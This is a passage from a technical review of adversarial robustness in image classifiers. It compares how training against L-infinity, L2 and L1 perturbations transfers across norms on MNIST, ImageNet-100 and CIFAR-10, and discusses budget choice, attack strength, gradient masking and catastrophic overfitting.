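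L2 budgets of 1.5 or 2 may be unreasonably large for MNIST, depending on how far apart digits of different classes lie. Schott and colleagues' tests of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, provide a rough indication of that distance. The median L2 perturbation needed to change the classifier's label was 1.5, so for about half of the test digits, a change of that size or smaller leaves the image closer to a training example of another class than to any of its own.

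Other classifiers nevertheless do better at these budgets, so the size of the budgets does not explain the L-infinity-trained network's lower accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh's L2-trained network kept 71.8% accuracy at 2. Schott and colleagues' second classifier, which compares images with learned models of the digits, this time without rounding, kept 80% at 1.5. Mądry and colleagues thought that perturbations could mislead people at an L2 length of around 4, about twice the larger budget.

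### Training on several norms at once

An obvious remedy is to include L2 and L1 attacks in training, which Tramèr and Boneh did in two ways. One network trained on L-infinity, L2 and L1 perturbations of every image and reached a union accuracy of 49.9%. The other trained only on whichever of the three raised the loss most, and reached 52.4%. The network trained on L-infinity alone reached 6.8%.

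A single network that matched each specialist in its own norm could have reached 71.8%, the L2-trained network's accuracy in L2. Neither version came close, partly because of masking. The second version kept 75.7% accuracy under L2 PGD but only 59.7% under the Boundary Attack, the same reversal as before. Tramèr and Boneh found that both networks had again learned threshold filters, which protected them against L-infinity attacks but hid the gradients that the L2 and L1 attacks needed during training. Those attacks then failed as they would have against a robust network, so training did little to correct the masking.

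Networks trained on L2 or L1 alone did not learn gradient-masking threshold filters, although they could have. Under L2 PGD, the L-infinity-trained network was more accurate than the network trained on that attack. Threshold filters would therefore have met the L2-trained network's training objective better than the solution it found, but that solution, unlike the filters, held up against other attacks. Tramèr and Boneh were surprised that the network did not learn the filters. Training that includes L-infinity attacks favours thresholds because they protect against those attacks, and the thresholds also mask gradients in the other two norms.

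They suggested training on attacks that need no gradient, or extending methods that prove robustness mathematically to several norms. They expected both to take a lot of computation. The proofs available at the time also guaranteed much less robustness than adversarial training appeared to provide.

The masking depends on nearly all MNIST pixels being black or white, which lets a threshold remove an L-infinity perturbation without losing the digit. CIFAR-10 pixels take values across the whole range, and there Tramèr and Boneh's gradient attacks on an L-infinity-trained network were much stronger than the Pointwise Attack, the reverse of the MNIST result.

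## ImageNet-100: why one budget per norm can mislead

The MNIST comparisons mostly fixed one budget per norm, and the choice of budget could determine the conclusion, as it did for L2-trained networks under L-infinity attacks. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) noted that earlier transfer studies had used small images and a single budget for each attack. They used larger photographs, varied the budget in both training and testing, and found some evidence that L2 training carries over to other attacks better than L-infinity training does.

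### The grid of networks and attacks

The dataset, ImageNet-100, contains every tenth class of ImageNet's standard 1,000. The images are 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet. All the networks are ResNet-50s, a common architecture with 50 layers.

Every attack targeted one of the 99 wrong classes, picked at random, and changed the image to lower the network's loss for that class. Causing any wrong answer is easier than causing a specific one, so these accuracies are probably higher than an untargeted test would give. The networks trained only on attacked images, with each attack's budget drawn at random between zero and the training budget. A network with a training budget of 8/255 therefore trained on attacks with an average budget of 4/255. The Lp attacks took ten steps in training and 50 in testing.

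Of the 32 attacks, six are bounded in L-infinity, six in L2 and seven in L1, each with a different budget. The other 13 either warp the image or alter its JPEG-compressed form. Kang and colleagues give the budgets for pixel values between 0 and 255. On the 0–1 scale, they run from 1/255 to 32/255 in L-infinity, from 0.59 to 18.8 in L2 and from 37.5 to 2,400 in L1, doubling at each step. The largest L1 budget lets an attacker change 2,400 values from zero to full intensity, about 1.6% of the values in the image. The usual ImageNet budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 255 in L1 are well within these ranges.

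Testing every network against every attack gave a grid of accuracies, with a row for each training budget and a column for each attack budget.

### Where a range should start and stop

Kang and colleagues used two rules to choose the ranges. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate on attacked images as an ordinary network is on unaltered ones. At the largest, the attack should either substantially reduce the accuracy of networks trained against it or distort the images enough to confuse people.

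If the range of tested budgets starts too high, it hides any transfer at smaller budgets, because networks trained against other attacks already fail at the smallest budget tested. If it stops too low, almost every network stays accurate under attack and transfer looks complete.

The same group made the rules more precise a few months later in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). They doubled the budget until a network trained against the attack fell below 25% accuracy or people could no longer recognise the images. They also advised using adversarially trained networks to set the range of budgets, because many attacks distort an image only slightly when they target an undefended network but much more, at the same budget, when they target a trained one.

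The follow-up gives the best accuracy that adversarial training against each norm achieved at each budget, this time under 200-step attacks. To make the three norms more comparable, Kang and colleagues chose budgets with similar accuracies, so they left out the L1 budget of 150.

| L-infinity budget | Best accuracy | L2 budget | Best accuracy | L1 budget | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
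| 1/255 | 84.6% | 0.59 | 85.0% | 37.5 | 84.4% |
| 2/255 | 82.1% | 1.18 | 83.5% | 75 | 82.7% |
| 4/255 | 76.2% | 2.35 | 79.6% | 300 | 76.3% |
| 8/255 | 66.9% | 4.71 | 72.6% | 600 | 68.9% |
| 16/255 | 40.1% | 9.41 | 59.1% | 1,200 | 56.4% |
| 32/255 | 12.9% | 18.8 | 19.9% | 2,400 | 36.1% |

The match is close in the first three rows but loose in the last, where accuracy is almost three times as high under the largest L1 budget as under the largest L-infinity budget.

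In their first paper, Kang and colleagues truncated their own grid to show how a badly chosen range of budgets can mislead. With the small L1 budgets and the large L-infinity and L2 budgets removed, the L1 attack looked stronger than the other two. The full grid showed that this was an artefact of the missing columns.

Depending on which budgets are chosen from the table, either norm can look like the stronger attack. The best accuracy averages 53.8% over the three largest L1 budgets and 81.0% over the three smallest L-infinity budgets, so L1 seems much stronger. Over the three smallest L1 budgets and the three largest L-infinity budgets, the averages are 81.1% and 40.0%, so L-infinity seems stronger. The choice of budgets can distort estimates of transfer in the same way. In the follow-up, two restricted budget ranges gave opposite impressions of how L-infinity training affects robustness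 to L2 attacks.

Testing a single budget per norm is still common, though it is the narrowest range possible. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark with 23 types of perturbation and six datasets, tests at 4/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 75 in L1, and describes these as standard choices. Croce and Hein's L1 budget for ImageNet is 255, more than three times the benchmark's. On ImageNet-100, an L1 budget of 75 was about as hard to withstand as 2/255 in L-infinity, and 300 was about as hard as 4/255. By that measure, a benchmark that pairs 4/255 with 75 tests L1 more mildly than L-infinity, and an L-infinity-trained network will seem to transfer better to L1 than it would at 255.

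The usual CIFAR-10 budgets also differ in difficulty. In the follow-up's CIFAR-10 experiments, which used a smaller network, ResNet-56, the best accuracy at 8/255 in L-infinity was 71.3%. In L2, it was 86.4% at 0.31 and 79.6% at 0.63, so the usual budget of 0.5 is a considerably milder test. In L1, it was 73.8% at 6.1 and 47.4% at 24.5, which suggests that the usual budget of 12 is harsher than 8/255. Raw accuracies at these three budgets therefore partly reflect how hard each test is. The retained share corrects for much of this difference because it divides a network's accuracy by that of a network trained for the norm being tested.

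### Conclusions that do not depend on the scale

Comparable ranges do not fully solve the problem, because attacks in different norms can gain strength at different rates. Doubling the L-infinity budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers the best accuracy by 27 points, while doubling the L2 budget from 4.71 to 9.41 lowers it by 13.5. An average across budgets therefore depends on their spacing, even if the endpoints are well chosen.

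Kang and colleagues responded by accepting only conclusions that hold however the budgets are rescaled. This means comparing two rows of the grid column by column. If one network is more accurate than another at every L1 budget in the range, rescaling the L1 budgets cannot reverse their ranking. But a claim that a network is "more robust to L2 than to L1" compares columns from different norms, so a different choice of budgets could overturn it.

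Their main finding about Lp norms comes from such a comparison. They compared the networks trained in L-infinity at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 with those trained in L2 at 1.18, 2.35, 4.71, 9.41 and 18.8. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against L-infinity attacks and more accurate against all the others. The comparison covers every budget at which L-infinity training helped, so the result does not depend on how the strength of L-infinity attacks grows with the budget. An L2-trained network could therefore replace any of the L-infinity-trained ones, with the same trade-off in accuracy.

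The network trained at the largest L2 budget also did well against the stronger half of the attacks. Its accuracy was comparable to or better than that of the best L-infinity-trained network, even when Kang and colleagues could pick a different L-infinity training budget for each attack. But they called L2 training only "weakly better".

### How much of the L2 advantage is transfer

An L2 ball of radius 1.18 contains an L-infinity ball of radius 0.77/255, which is 77% of the L-infinity budget in the first pair. The proportion is the same in all five pairs because both budgets double from one pair to the next. The L2 attacker in training could therefore make any change within 77% of the L-infinity budget, so the small loss against L-infinity attacks is not very surprising. The largest L2 ball inside the L-infinity ball, however, has a radius of only a third of one percent of the paired L2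 budget.

The usual ImageNet budgets are less favourable to L2 training, because there it guarantees robustness to only a third of the L-infinity budget. At those budgets, an L2-trained network would probably lose more accuracy to L-infinity attacks than it did in this experiment. The grid shows that L2 training with a generous budget is a good substitute for L-infinity training, but not which is better at the usual budgets.

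The higher accuracy against L2 attacks is also expected, since only one network in each pair had trained on them. L1 was the only one of the three norms new to both networks. Neither network's training ball contains the L1 attack balls, because even the largest L2 ball contains an L1 ball of radius only 18.8, half the smallest L1 budget tested. The evidence that L2 training transfers better across norms therefore comes from the L1 columns, which used the weakest of the three attacks.

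### The weakness of the L1 attack

Kang and colleagues avoided PGD in L1 because projecting each step back into the allowed set is complicated when the set limits both the total change and the range of every pixel value. They used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection. At each step, it ranks the image's pixel values by the size of their gradients. Starting from the original image, it moves the top-ranked values all the way to 0 or 1, in the direction the gradient indicates, until the budget runs out. This gives a target image inside the allowed set, and the attack moves the current image part of the way towards it.

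At step t, the attack moves the image 1/t of the way to that step's target. The first step goes all the way, the second goes halfway and the fiftieth goes only 2% of the way. The final image is therefore the plain average of all 50 targets. Poor early targets stay in that average, and late steps can make only small corrections.

Tramèr and Boneh compared this attack with SLIDE, their own L1 attack, on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, running each for up to 1,000 steps. With a suitable number of values updated per step, SLIDE raised the loss far more. They suspect the shrinking steps cause this gap. These steps suit convex functions, which have no poor local optima, but on a neural network they put too much weight on the start of the search and make the search more likely to get stuck. The comparison did not include ImageNet or adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show how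 much too high the ImageNet-100 accuracies in L1 are.

The L-infinity and L2 results against PGD do not depend on the Frank-Wolfe attack, so the small loss of L-infinity accuracy under L2 training stands. The L1 advantage of L2 training is less certain, but a stronger attack would reverse it only by finding many more failures in the L2-trained networks than in the L-infinity-trained ones. On MNIST, stronger attacks removed most of the L-infinity-trained network's apparent L1 accuracy but very little of the L2-trained network's. MNIST's black and white pixels caused much of that gap, but the result still gives some reason to expect that L2-trained networks would keep their L1 advantage on ImageNet-100, even if its size changed.

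A weak attack distorts the comparison of attack strengths more. The rules let a range grow until the attack badly lowers accuracy or makes the images hard to recognise, so a weak attack can end up with larger budgets than a strong one would. The L1 range's extension to 2,400 may therefore reflect the weakness of Frank-Wolfe as much as the nature of L1 perturbations. The L1-trained networks were also trained against this weak attack, so they may be less robust than L1 training could have made them.

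PGD could be too weak in the other norms as well. The follow-up mentions an L-infinity-trained network whose apparent L2 robustness fell substantially under an attack with a million PGD steps, and warns that true transfer may be lower than its own results suggest. Kang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-100 tests with 50 steps instead of 200 and saw only minor changes. This suggests that too few steps wasn't the problem, but gradient masking can defeat a gradient attack however long it runs, and they used no gradient-free attacks. If masking did inflate the L2 accuracy of the L-infinity-trained networks, as it had on MNIST, the advantage of L2 training would be larger than they reported. They released their trained networks, so other researchers can rerun the tests with stronger attacks.

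### A score over six budgets

The follow-up condenses each norm's six columns into one number, called Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies at those budgets).

UAR is close to a retained share computed over a range of budgets instead of at one. The denominator uses the best trained network at each budget separately, so even a network tested in its own norm usually scores below 100. UAR sums over budgets and so depends on their spacing, which is why Kang and colleagues first matched the ranges by accuracy.

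These scores are for networks trained against L1 attacks alone and networks trained against L1 and L-infinity attacks together. Each step of joint training used whichever of the two attacks raised the loss more.

| L1 training budget | L-infinity UAR, L1 only | L1 UAR, L1 only | Added L-infinity budget | L-infinity UAR, joint | L1 UAR, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 70 | 2/255 | 48 | 66 |
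| 600 | 54 | 81 | 4/255 | 51 | 72 |
| 1,200 | 59 | 87 | 8/255 | 44 | 62 |

L1 training gave robustness to L-infinity attacks well beyond the guaranteed radius. An L1 ball of radius 300 contains an L-infinity ball of only about 0.5/255, below the smallest budget tested, yet the network trained at 300 scored 50 against L-infinity attacks. Matching the best L-infinity-trained networks at 1/255 and 2/255 would account for only 46 of those points, so unless it beat them at those budgets, it must have kept some accuracy at 4/255 or above. The L-infinity tests used PGD, so the weakness of Frank-Wolfe could affect these scores only through training.

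Transfer in the other direction was less favourable. Kang and colleagues found that L-infinity training could reduce robustness to L1 attacks. They report that adversarial training on one kind of distortion typically helps against another at small budgets and hurts at larger ones. A single L1 budget would have shown only one of these effects. The L1 results here come from the Frank-Wolfe attack, so a stronger attack could change the budget at which training starts to hurt.

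Adding L-infinity attacks to L1 training lowered the scores in both norms because the jointly trained networks overfitted. With maximum budgets of 16/255 in L-infinity and 2,400 in L1, two such networks reached 86% to 88% accuracy against attacks on the training images but only 16% to 24% on the validation images. Networks trained on one of the two norms alone reached 63% in L-infinity and 59% in L1 on the validation images. At small budgets, joint training did almost as well as training on each norm separately. Combining L-infinity with L2 did not cause this problem, and it slightly improved transfer to L1 compared with L2 training alone.

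The follow-up also compared scores across networks trained against other distortions, such as artificial fog or warping. Networks with higher scores in one Lp norm tended to have higher scores in the other two, and Kang and colleagues concluded that testing in several Lp norms adds little variety. However, each correlation uses only seven defences and excludes any trained on either of the norms compared, so it cannot show whether training on one norm protects against another. Scores in two norms can be far apart, as with the network trained at an L1 budget of 1,200, which scored 87 in L1 and 59 in L-infinity.

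### Mismatched budgets in later work

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tests networks against attack budgets that differ from the one used in training. On CIFAR-10, separately trained ResNet-18 networks lost substantial accuracy under such a mismatch, as the MNIST network had just past its training budget. Their internal representations of the classes formed distinct clusters at the matching budget, but these clusters broke up as the mismatch grew. The paper instead proposes a single network that takes the expected perturbation level as an extra input and learns from many levels. This network still performed well when it was given the wrong level.

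*MultiRobustBench* (2023) also covers a range of attack strengths. Its public leaderboard tests existing defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like UAR, it compares each defence's accuracy with an estimate of the best attainable against each attack alone. Most of its attacks need full access to the network, and *MultiRobustBench* warns that its results may be inaccurate for defences that do not suit such attacks.

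## L1 robustness: how stronger attacks lowered the measured transfer

The L1 results on ImageNet-100 came from a weak attack, so how well robustness transfers to L1 remained uncertain. Researchers have since built stronger L1 attacks and used them to test published CIFAR-10 networks. One L-infinity-trained network had 12.5% accuracy under EAD, the elastic-net attack from the MNIST experiments, but only 4.9% under the new attacks. The accuracy of its L2-trained counterpart fell from 36.4% to 26.9%.

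### How many values to change at once

Plain PGD is slow in L1 because each step changes a single value. Starting from the original image, 100 steps can change at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE (Sparse L1 Descent) to avoid this problem. At each step, it keeps a fixed share of the gradient's entries, those with the largest absolute values, and drops any that would push an input value already at 0 or 1 out of range. It then changes the corresponding input values by equal amounts, each in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back onto the L1 ball. With a suitable share, SLIDE outperformed both plain PGD and the Frank-Wolfe attack by a wide margin.

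The result depends heavily on that share. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) ran 100 steps of SLIDE with five values of the share on 12 CIFAR-10 networks, including two ResNet-50s that Engstrom and colleagues released in 2019. The table gives the robust accuracy of those two at an L1 budget of 12.

| Share of values changed per step | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 34.0% | 49.6% |
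| 0.3% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| 1% (default) | 14.2% | 35.1% |
| 3% | 17.0% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 59.4% | 67.4% |

A researcher using a share of 10% would have concluded that L-infinity training transfers well to L1. The default of 1%, or about 31 values, was the strongest setting for eight of the 12 networks. A share of 3% was stronger for three others, all trained on L1 attacks, so no single setting compares the networks fairly.

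### How the limits on pixel values hide part of the allowed set

An L1 attack must keep the image inside both the L1 ball and the box of valid images, where every value is between 0 and 1. In L-infinity, both limits apply to each value separately, so an attack can enforce one and then the other. In L1, all values share a single budget, so whatever is left when one value reaches 0 or 1 can be used to change others. The box also matters more in L1 because the usual budget of 12 is large enough to push individual values to 0 or 1.

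SLIDE and the L1 attack of Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) both project onto the L1 ball and then clip the values to the valid range. A two-pixel example shows what this loses. Suppose the pixels have brightness 0.8 and 0.2, the L1 budget is 0.5, and a gradient step moves them to 1.6 and 0.6. The changes of +0.8 and +0.4 add up to 1.2, which exceeds the budget.

Projection onto the L1 ball subtracts the same amount, 0.35, from both changes so that they add up to 0.5. This leaves changes of +0.45 and +0.05 and puts the pixels at 1.25 and 0.25. Clipping then lowers the first pixel to 1. The final changes are +0.2 and +0.05, so half the budget is unused.

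The exact projection takes account of the fact that the first pixel can rise by only 0.2. It also subtracts a common amount, λ, but caps each change at the room that the pixel has left:

min(0.8 − λ, 0.2) + min(0.4 − λ, 0.8) = 0.5.

The solution is λ = 0.1, which changes the pixels by +0.2 and +0.3, to 1 and 0.5. This uses the whole budget and moves the second pixel six times as far as the shortcut did.

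For a full image, write x for the original, u for the point that the step reached, and γᵢ for the room between xᵢ and the limit in the direction of the change. The exact projection finds the λ for which

Σ max(0, min(|uᵢ − xᵢ| − λ, γᵢ)) = ε,

or uses λ = 0 if the capped changes already fit within the budget. Croce and Hein showed that sorting the values is enough to find λ, in time proportional to d log d. The ordinary L1 projection takes about as long, so the shortcut saves almost nothing.

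They also proved that the shortcut never leaves the image further from the original in L1 than the exact projection does, and under mild conditions leaves it strictly closer. In simulations with random images, the difference was large for steps that changed fewer than about 50 values, and SLIDE's steps change 31. The exact projection stayed on the surface of the L1 ball, while the shortcut ended far inside it. The shortcut doesn't make any adversarial example impossible to reach, because neither projection moves a point that is already allowed, but it keeps pulling the search away from the surface, where the most damaging perturbations probably lie.

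The limits on pixel values also change the steepest step, which now pushes the values with the largest gradients to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out. The Frank-Wolfe attack chose its targets the same way. In a random image, a value can move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should be enough to change about 24 values. Croce and Hein calculated an average of 24.7, which partly justifies SLIDE's denser steps.

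### L1-APGD and L1-AutoAttack

Steps that change only 25 values would still be slow when an attack has just 100 of them. Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, therefore starts with dense steps and makes them sparser as it goes. It works as follows:

1. It spends the first 30% of its steps in an L1 ball of three times the budget, the next 30% in a ball of twice the budget and the last 40% in the ball of the actual budget. Between phases, it projects the best image so far into the smaller ball.
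2. Each phase begins with steps that change a fifth of all values, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. The L1 length of each step equals the radius of the ball.
3. At regular intervals, the attack counts how many values the best perturbation so far has changed and divides this number by 1.5. The next steps change that many values.
4. If the number has fallen by 5% or less since the last check, the attack divides the step length by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the radius. Otherwise it returns to the full step length and restarts from the best image so far.

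Every step ends with the exact projection. The larger balls help because the most damaging perturbations probably lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, and a search confined to that set takes many steps to find them. These points are inside a larger ball, so a search there can reach them more easily. By the end of the search, each step changed about 24 values on average, close to the theoretical figure, although the attack doesn't enforce this.

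With 100 steps, L1-APGD reduced accuracy to 8.0% for the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 and 30.2% for the L2-trained one, compared with 14.2% and 35.1% for SLIDE at its default share. On two other networks, L1-APGD without the larger balls lowered accuracy more in 25 steps than SLIDE did in 100.

L1-AutoAttack combines four attacks, again with no parameters for the user to set. Two are versions of L1-APGD with different losses, each run five times for 100 steps. The other two are L1 versions of FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries to the network per image. Clipping these changes to the valid range worked badly in L1, so Croce and Hein tripled the size of the changes and then applied the exact projection.

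The attack set includes Square Attack to detect gradient masking. One of the 12 networks, from Xiao and colleagues (2020), was already known to have masked gradients. Its accuracy was 79.4% on unaltered images, 78.6% under FAB and more than 32% under each version of L1-APGD. Accuracy fell to 20.2% under Square Attack and 16.9% under the full set.

### The corrected figures

The table compares the two ResNet-50s with a ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein trained on L1 attacks at a budget of 12. EAD and SLIDE used more computation here than in the 100-step tests. All figures are robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

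| L1 budget | Attack | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained | L1-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | EAD | 12.5% | 36.4% | 63.3% |
| 12 | SLIDE | 8.7% | 30.6% | 65.9% |
| 12 | L1-AutoAttack | 4.9% | 26.9% | 60.3% |
| 8 | EAD | 28.8% | 54.0% | 71.6% |
| 8 | SLIDE | 23.1% | 52.3% | 72.9% |
| 8 | L1-AutoAttack | 16.0% | 44.2% | 70.6% |

At a budget of 12, the L-infinity-trained network's retained share is 20% under EAD, 13% under SLIDE and 8% under L1-AutoAttack. Under the same three attacks, the L2-trained network's share is 58%, 46% and 45%. The stronger attacks also lowered the L1-trained network's accuracy slightly, but by a much smaller proportion, so a weak attack overstates transfer as well as robustness. These shares are approximate because the L1-trained network has a different architecture. For an L2-trained ResNet-18 from Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), the share under L1-AutoAttack is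 40%, which suggests that architecture is not the main reason for the gap between L2 and L-infinity training.

At a smaller budget of 8, the L-infinity-trained network retains 23% of the L1-trained network's accuracy, almost three times its share at 12, and the L2-trained ResNet-50 retains 63%. Tramèr and Boneh had found a similar share for L-infinity training at a budget of 7.84, using their own networks and an L-infinity training budget of only 4/255. Their L-infinity-trained network kept 16.4% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for their L1-trained network and 0.0% for their undefended network. L-infinity training therefore gives some L1 robustness on CIFAR-10, unlike on MNIST, but little of it remains at a budget of 12.

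The difference between L-infinity and L2 training also holds across the other networks Croce and Hein tested. Excluding Xiao and colleagues' network, the four L-infinity-trained networks kept 4.9% to 15.1% accuracy at an L1 budget of 12, and the three L2-trained networks kept 24.0% to 31.0%. At a budget of 8, the L-infinity-trained networks kept 16.0% to 30.1% and the L2-trained networks 42.9% to 50.7%. The ranges don't overlap at either budget, even though the networks differ in architecture and some were trained on extra images.

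On CIFAR-100, at a budget of 12, an L-infinity-trained network kept 3.1% and an L2-trained one kept 12.1%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 60, an L-infinity-trained network kept 4.4% and an L2-trained one kept 40.5%.

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) reported L1 robustness of 81.18% for an L-infinity-trained network, and Xu and Yang (2020) reported 59.63% for another. L1-AutoAttack measured only 15.1% and 7.6%. Kim and colleagues could not share their original network, so Croce and Hein retrained it with the published code. Retraining is unlikely to explain the 66-point gap, because the new network matched the robust accuracy that the original evaluation code gave.

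EAD and SLIDE, two attacks that existed before the two papers, also reveal the problem without L1-APGD. EAD lowered the two networks' robust accuracy to 24.4% and 18.1%, and SLIDE lowered it to 19.9% and 13.9%. The corrections were much smaller for networks trained on L1 attacks together with L2 and L-infinity ones. Two networks from Maini and colleagues fell from 54.0% to 46.8% and from 53.0% to 46.5%, and one from Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) fell from 55.0% to 51.9%.

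### Why training on L1 attacks first failed

Calculating a retained share in L1 requires a network trained on L1 attacks, and early attempts to train one often failed. Croce and Hein report that when Maini and colleagues trained on L1 PGD alone, the network was less than 8% robust at a budget of 12. With that network's robustness as the denominator, the L2-trained ResNet-50's retained share would have been more than 300%.

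Croce and Hein saw a similar failure when they trained a network on ten-step SLIDE with the default share of 1%. At first the network became robust to both SLIDE and L1-APGD. After about 4,000 training steps, its accuracy dropped to nearly zero under 100 steps of L1-APGD but stayed high under SLIDE.

This is called catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the attack used in training but loses robustness to other attacks with the same norm and budget. It can still resist the training attack on new images, so testing with that attack does not reveal the failure. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) had described the effect in L-infinity training with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. In L1 training, ten steps were not enough to prevent it.

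Croce and Hein suspected that SLIDE's perturbations all change a similar number of values, so the network never trains on the rest of the allowed set. Two remedies that vary or increase this number support their hypothesis. Tramèr and Boneh had already found that changing a fixed share of the values led to overfitting, so they drew the share at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20%. They used 20 steps because ten made the attack too weak. This is how they trained the network that kept 66.2% at 7.84, although they had no attack as strong as L1-APGD to test it with. Croce and Hein prevented the collapse by raising SLIDE's share to 5%, but the network was only about 50% robust at 12, probably because the attack is weaker at that setting.

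Training on ten steps of L1-APGD worked better. L1-APGD is designed to vary how many values it changes, and it is also a stronger attack. The network kept 87.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 60.3% under L1-AutoAttack. Its accuracy was slightly lower, 59.7%, under five older attacks combined, perhaps because it had overfitted a little to L1-APGD. The best earlier network, from Madaan and colleagues, kept 51.8% under the same five attacks.

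In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues traced the failure more specifically to the practice of changing only the values with the largest gradients, which strongly favours sparse perturbations. A network can overfit to these and remain vulnerable to denser perturbations within the same L1 budget.

Their method, Fast-EG-L1, takes one step along the full gradient, as an L2 attack would, and then projects the result onto an L1 ball:

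δ ← projection of (δ + √ε · g / ‖g‖₂),

where g is the gradient of the loss. The ball used in training has twice the radius of the one used in testing. With equal radii, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 38.15%, compared with 50.27% at twice the radius and 48.10% at three times. The projection itself probably explains part of this. A dense step of L2 length √12 can have an L1 size of up to 192, and shrinking that to 12 sets most of the changes to zero, which makes the perturbation sparse again. A larger ball preserves more of them.

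Fast-EG-L1 produces less robust models than multi-step training but takes about a quarter of the time. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, multi-step Auto-PGD training took 2.58 hours and reached 55.77% robust accuracy at a budget of 12, while Fast-EG-L1 took 0.67 hours and reached 50.27%. The best of the other fast methods reached 48.35% in 1.01 hours, and the fast gradient sign method with a random start reached 36.29%. However, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations* that fast training methods for other norms do not properly prevent catastrophic overfitting in L0.

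### Whether newer attacks lower the figures further

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 20 CIFAR-10 networks with a different kind of attack set, in which each attack looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. One run therefore gives the robust accuracy at every budget. They built the set by repeatedly adding whichever attack, or extra steps of an attack, brought the measured accuracies closest to the lowest known ones for the computation spent. The L1 set consists mainly of a minimum-perturbation version of L1-APGD that keeps the original's exact projection and sparse steps. It also includes Matyasko and Chau's attack from the MNIST experiments.

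The largest version of the set uses 12,000 forward and backward passes through the network. The table gives results for this version and for L1-AutoAttack on 1,000 images at a budget of 12.

| Network | L1-AutoAttack | 2026 attack set |
|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, L-infinity-trained | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, L2-trained | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Augustin and colleagues, L2-trained | 31.0% | 29.2% |
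| Jiang and colleagues, L1-trained | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Maini and colleagues, trained on all three norms | 41.3% | 40.3% |

The new set does not lower the figures for Engstrom and colleagues' two ResNet-50s. On the L2-trained one, it is a weaker test than L1-AutoAttack, despite using more than four times as many passes. L1-AutoAttack's results differ slightly from the 4.9% and 26.9% of 2021, perhaps because the test images were different. The largest correction in the table, 1.8 points for Augustin and colleagues' network, is too small to change the comparison between L2 and L-infinity training.

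Scionis and colleagues used only gradient attacks and warn that their set of attacks may misjudge networks with masked gradients. L1-AutoAttack has an advantage on such networks because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Both sets rely heavily on L1-APGD, so close agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The 2026 tests also cover newer networks. Based on the lower of the two results for each network, the L2-trained ones keep 26.2% to 43.1% at a budget of 12, and the L-infinity-trained ones keep 4.4% to 15.4%, except for one that has no measurable robustness in any of the three norms.

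Because the new attacks give accuracy at every budget, Scionis and colleagues could also compare networks without choosing a budget. They measured the area under each network's curve of accuracy against budget and divided it by the area for a hypothetical network that matches the best real one on each image. In L1, the L1-trained network scored 81.9%, the L2-trained networks 46.4% to 64.1%, and the L-infinity-trained ones 22.2% to 31.6%, with the same exception. L-infinity training does better on this measure than at a budget of 12 because the area includes smaller budgets, where more of its L1 robustness remains. Every L-infinity-trained network still scored below every L2-trained one.

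## CIFAR-10: a full table of transfer between three norms

The L1 comparisons so far mixed architectures, which made the retained shares approximate. In their fine-tuning paper, Croce and Hein trained the same architecture, a PreAct ResNet-18, separately on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. Their results cover all six directions of transfer between the norms.

Croce and Hein trained for 80 epochs with ten-step Auto-PGD attacks. They did three runs for each norm and kept the most robust checkpoint from each. For testing, they used the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack in each norm and left out FAB and Square Attack. They had found earlier that these two attacks alone accurately measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks. The table gives averages over the three runs.

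| Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

An undefended network of the same architecture classified 94.4% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack in any of the three norms. All the robustness in the table therefore comes from adversarial training. On MNIST, the undefended network had kept some accuracy in L2 and L1. The L-infinity-trained network's 6.3% in L1 is still very low, below the 10% that a program would score under any attack by giving every image the same label.

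The union column shows that largely the same images withstand all three attacks. For the L-infinity-trained and L1-trained networks, union accuracy equals the lowest single-norm accuracy, so an image that withstands the most damaging attack almost always withstands the other two. For the L2-trained network, at least 83% of the images that withstand the L1 attack also withstand the L-infinity attack. Tramèr and Boneh saw similar overlap in networks trained on several attacks, and suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly regardless of the perturbation.

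### Retained shares and guaranteed radii

The next table shows each accuracy divided by that of the specialist, the network trained for the norm being tested. The last column gives the guaranteed radius as a percentage of the tested budget.

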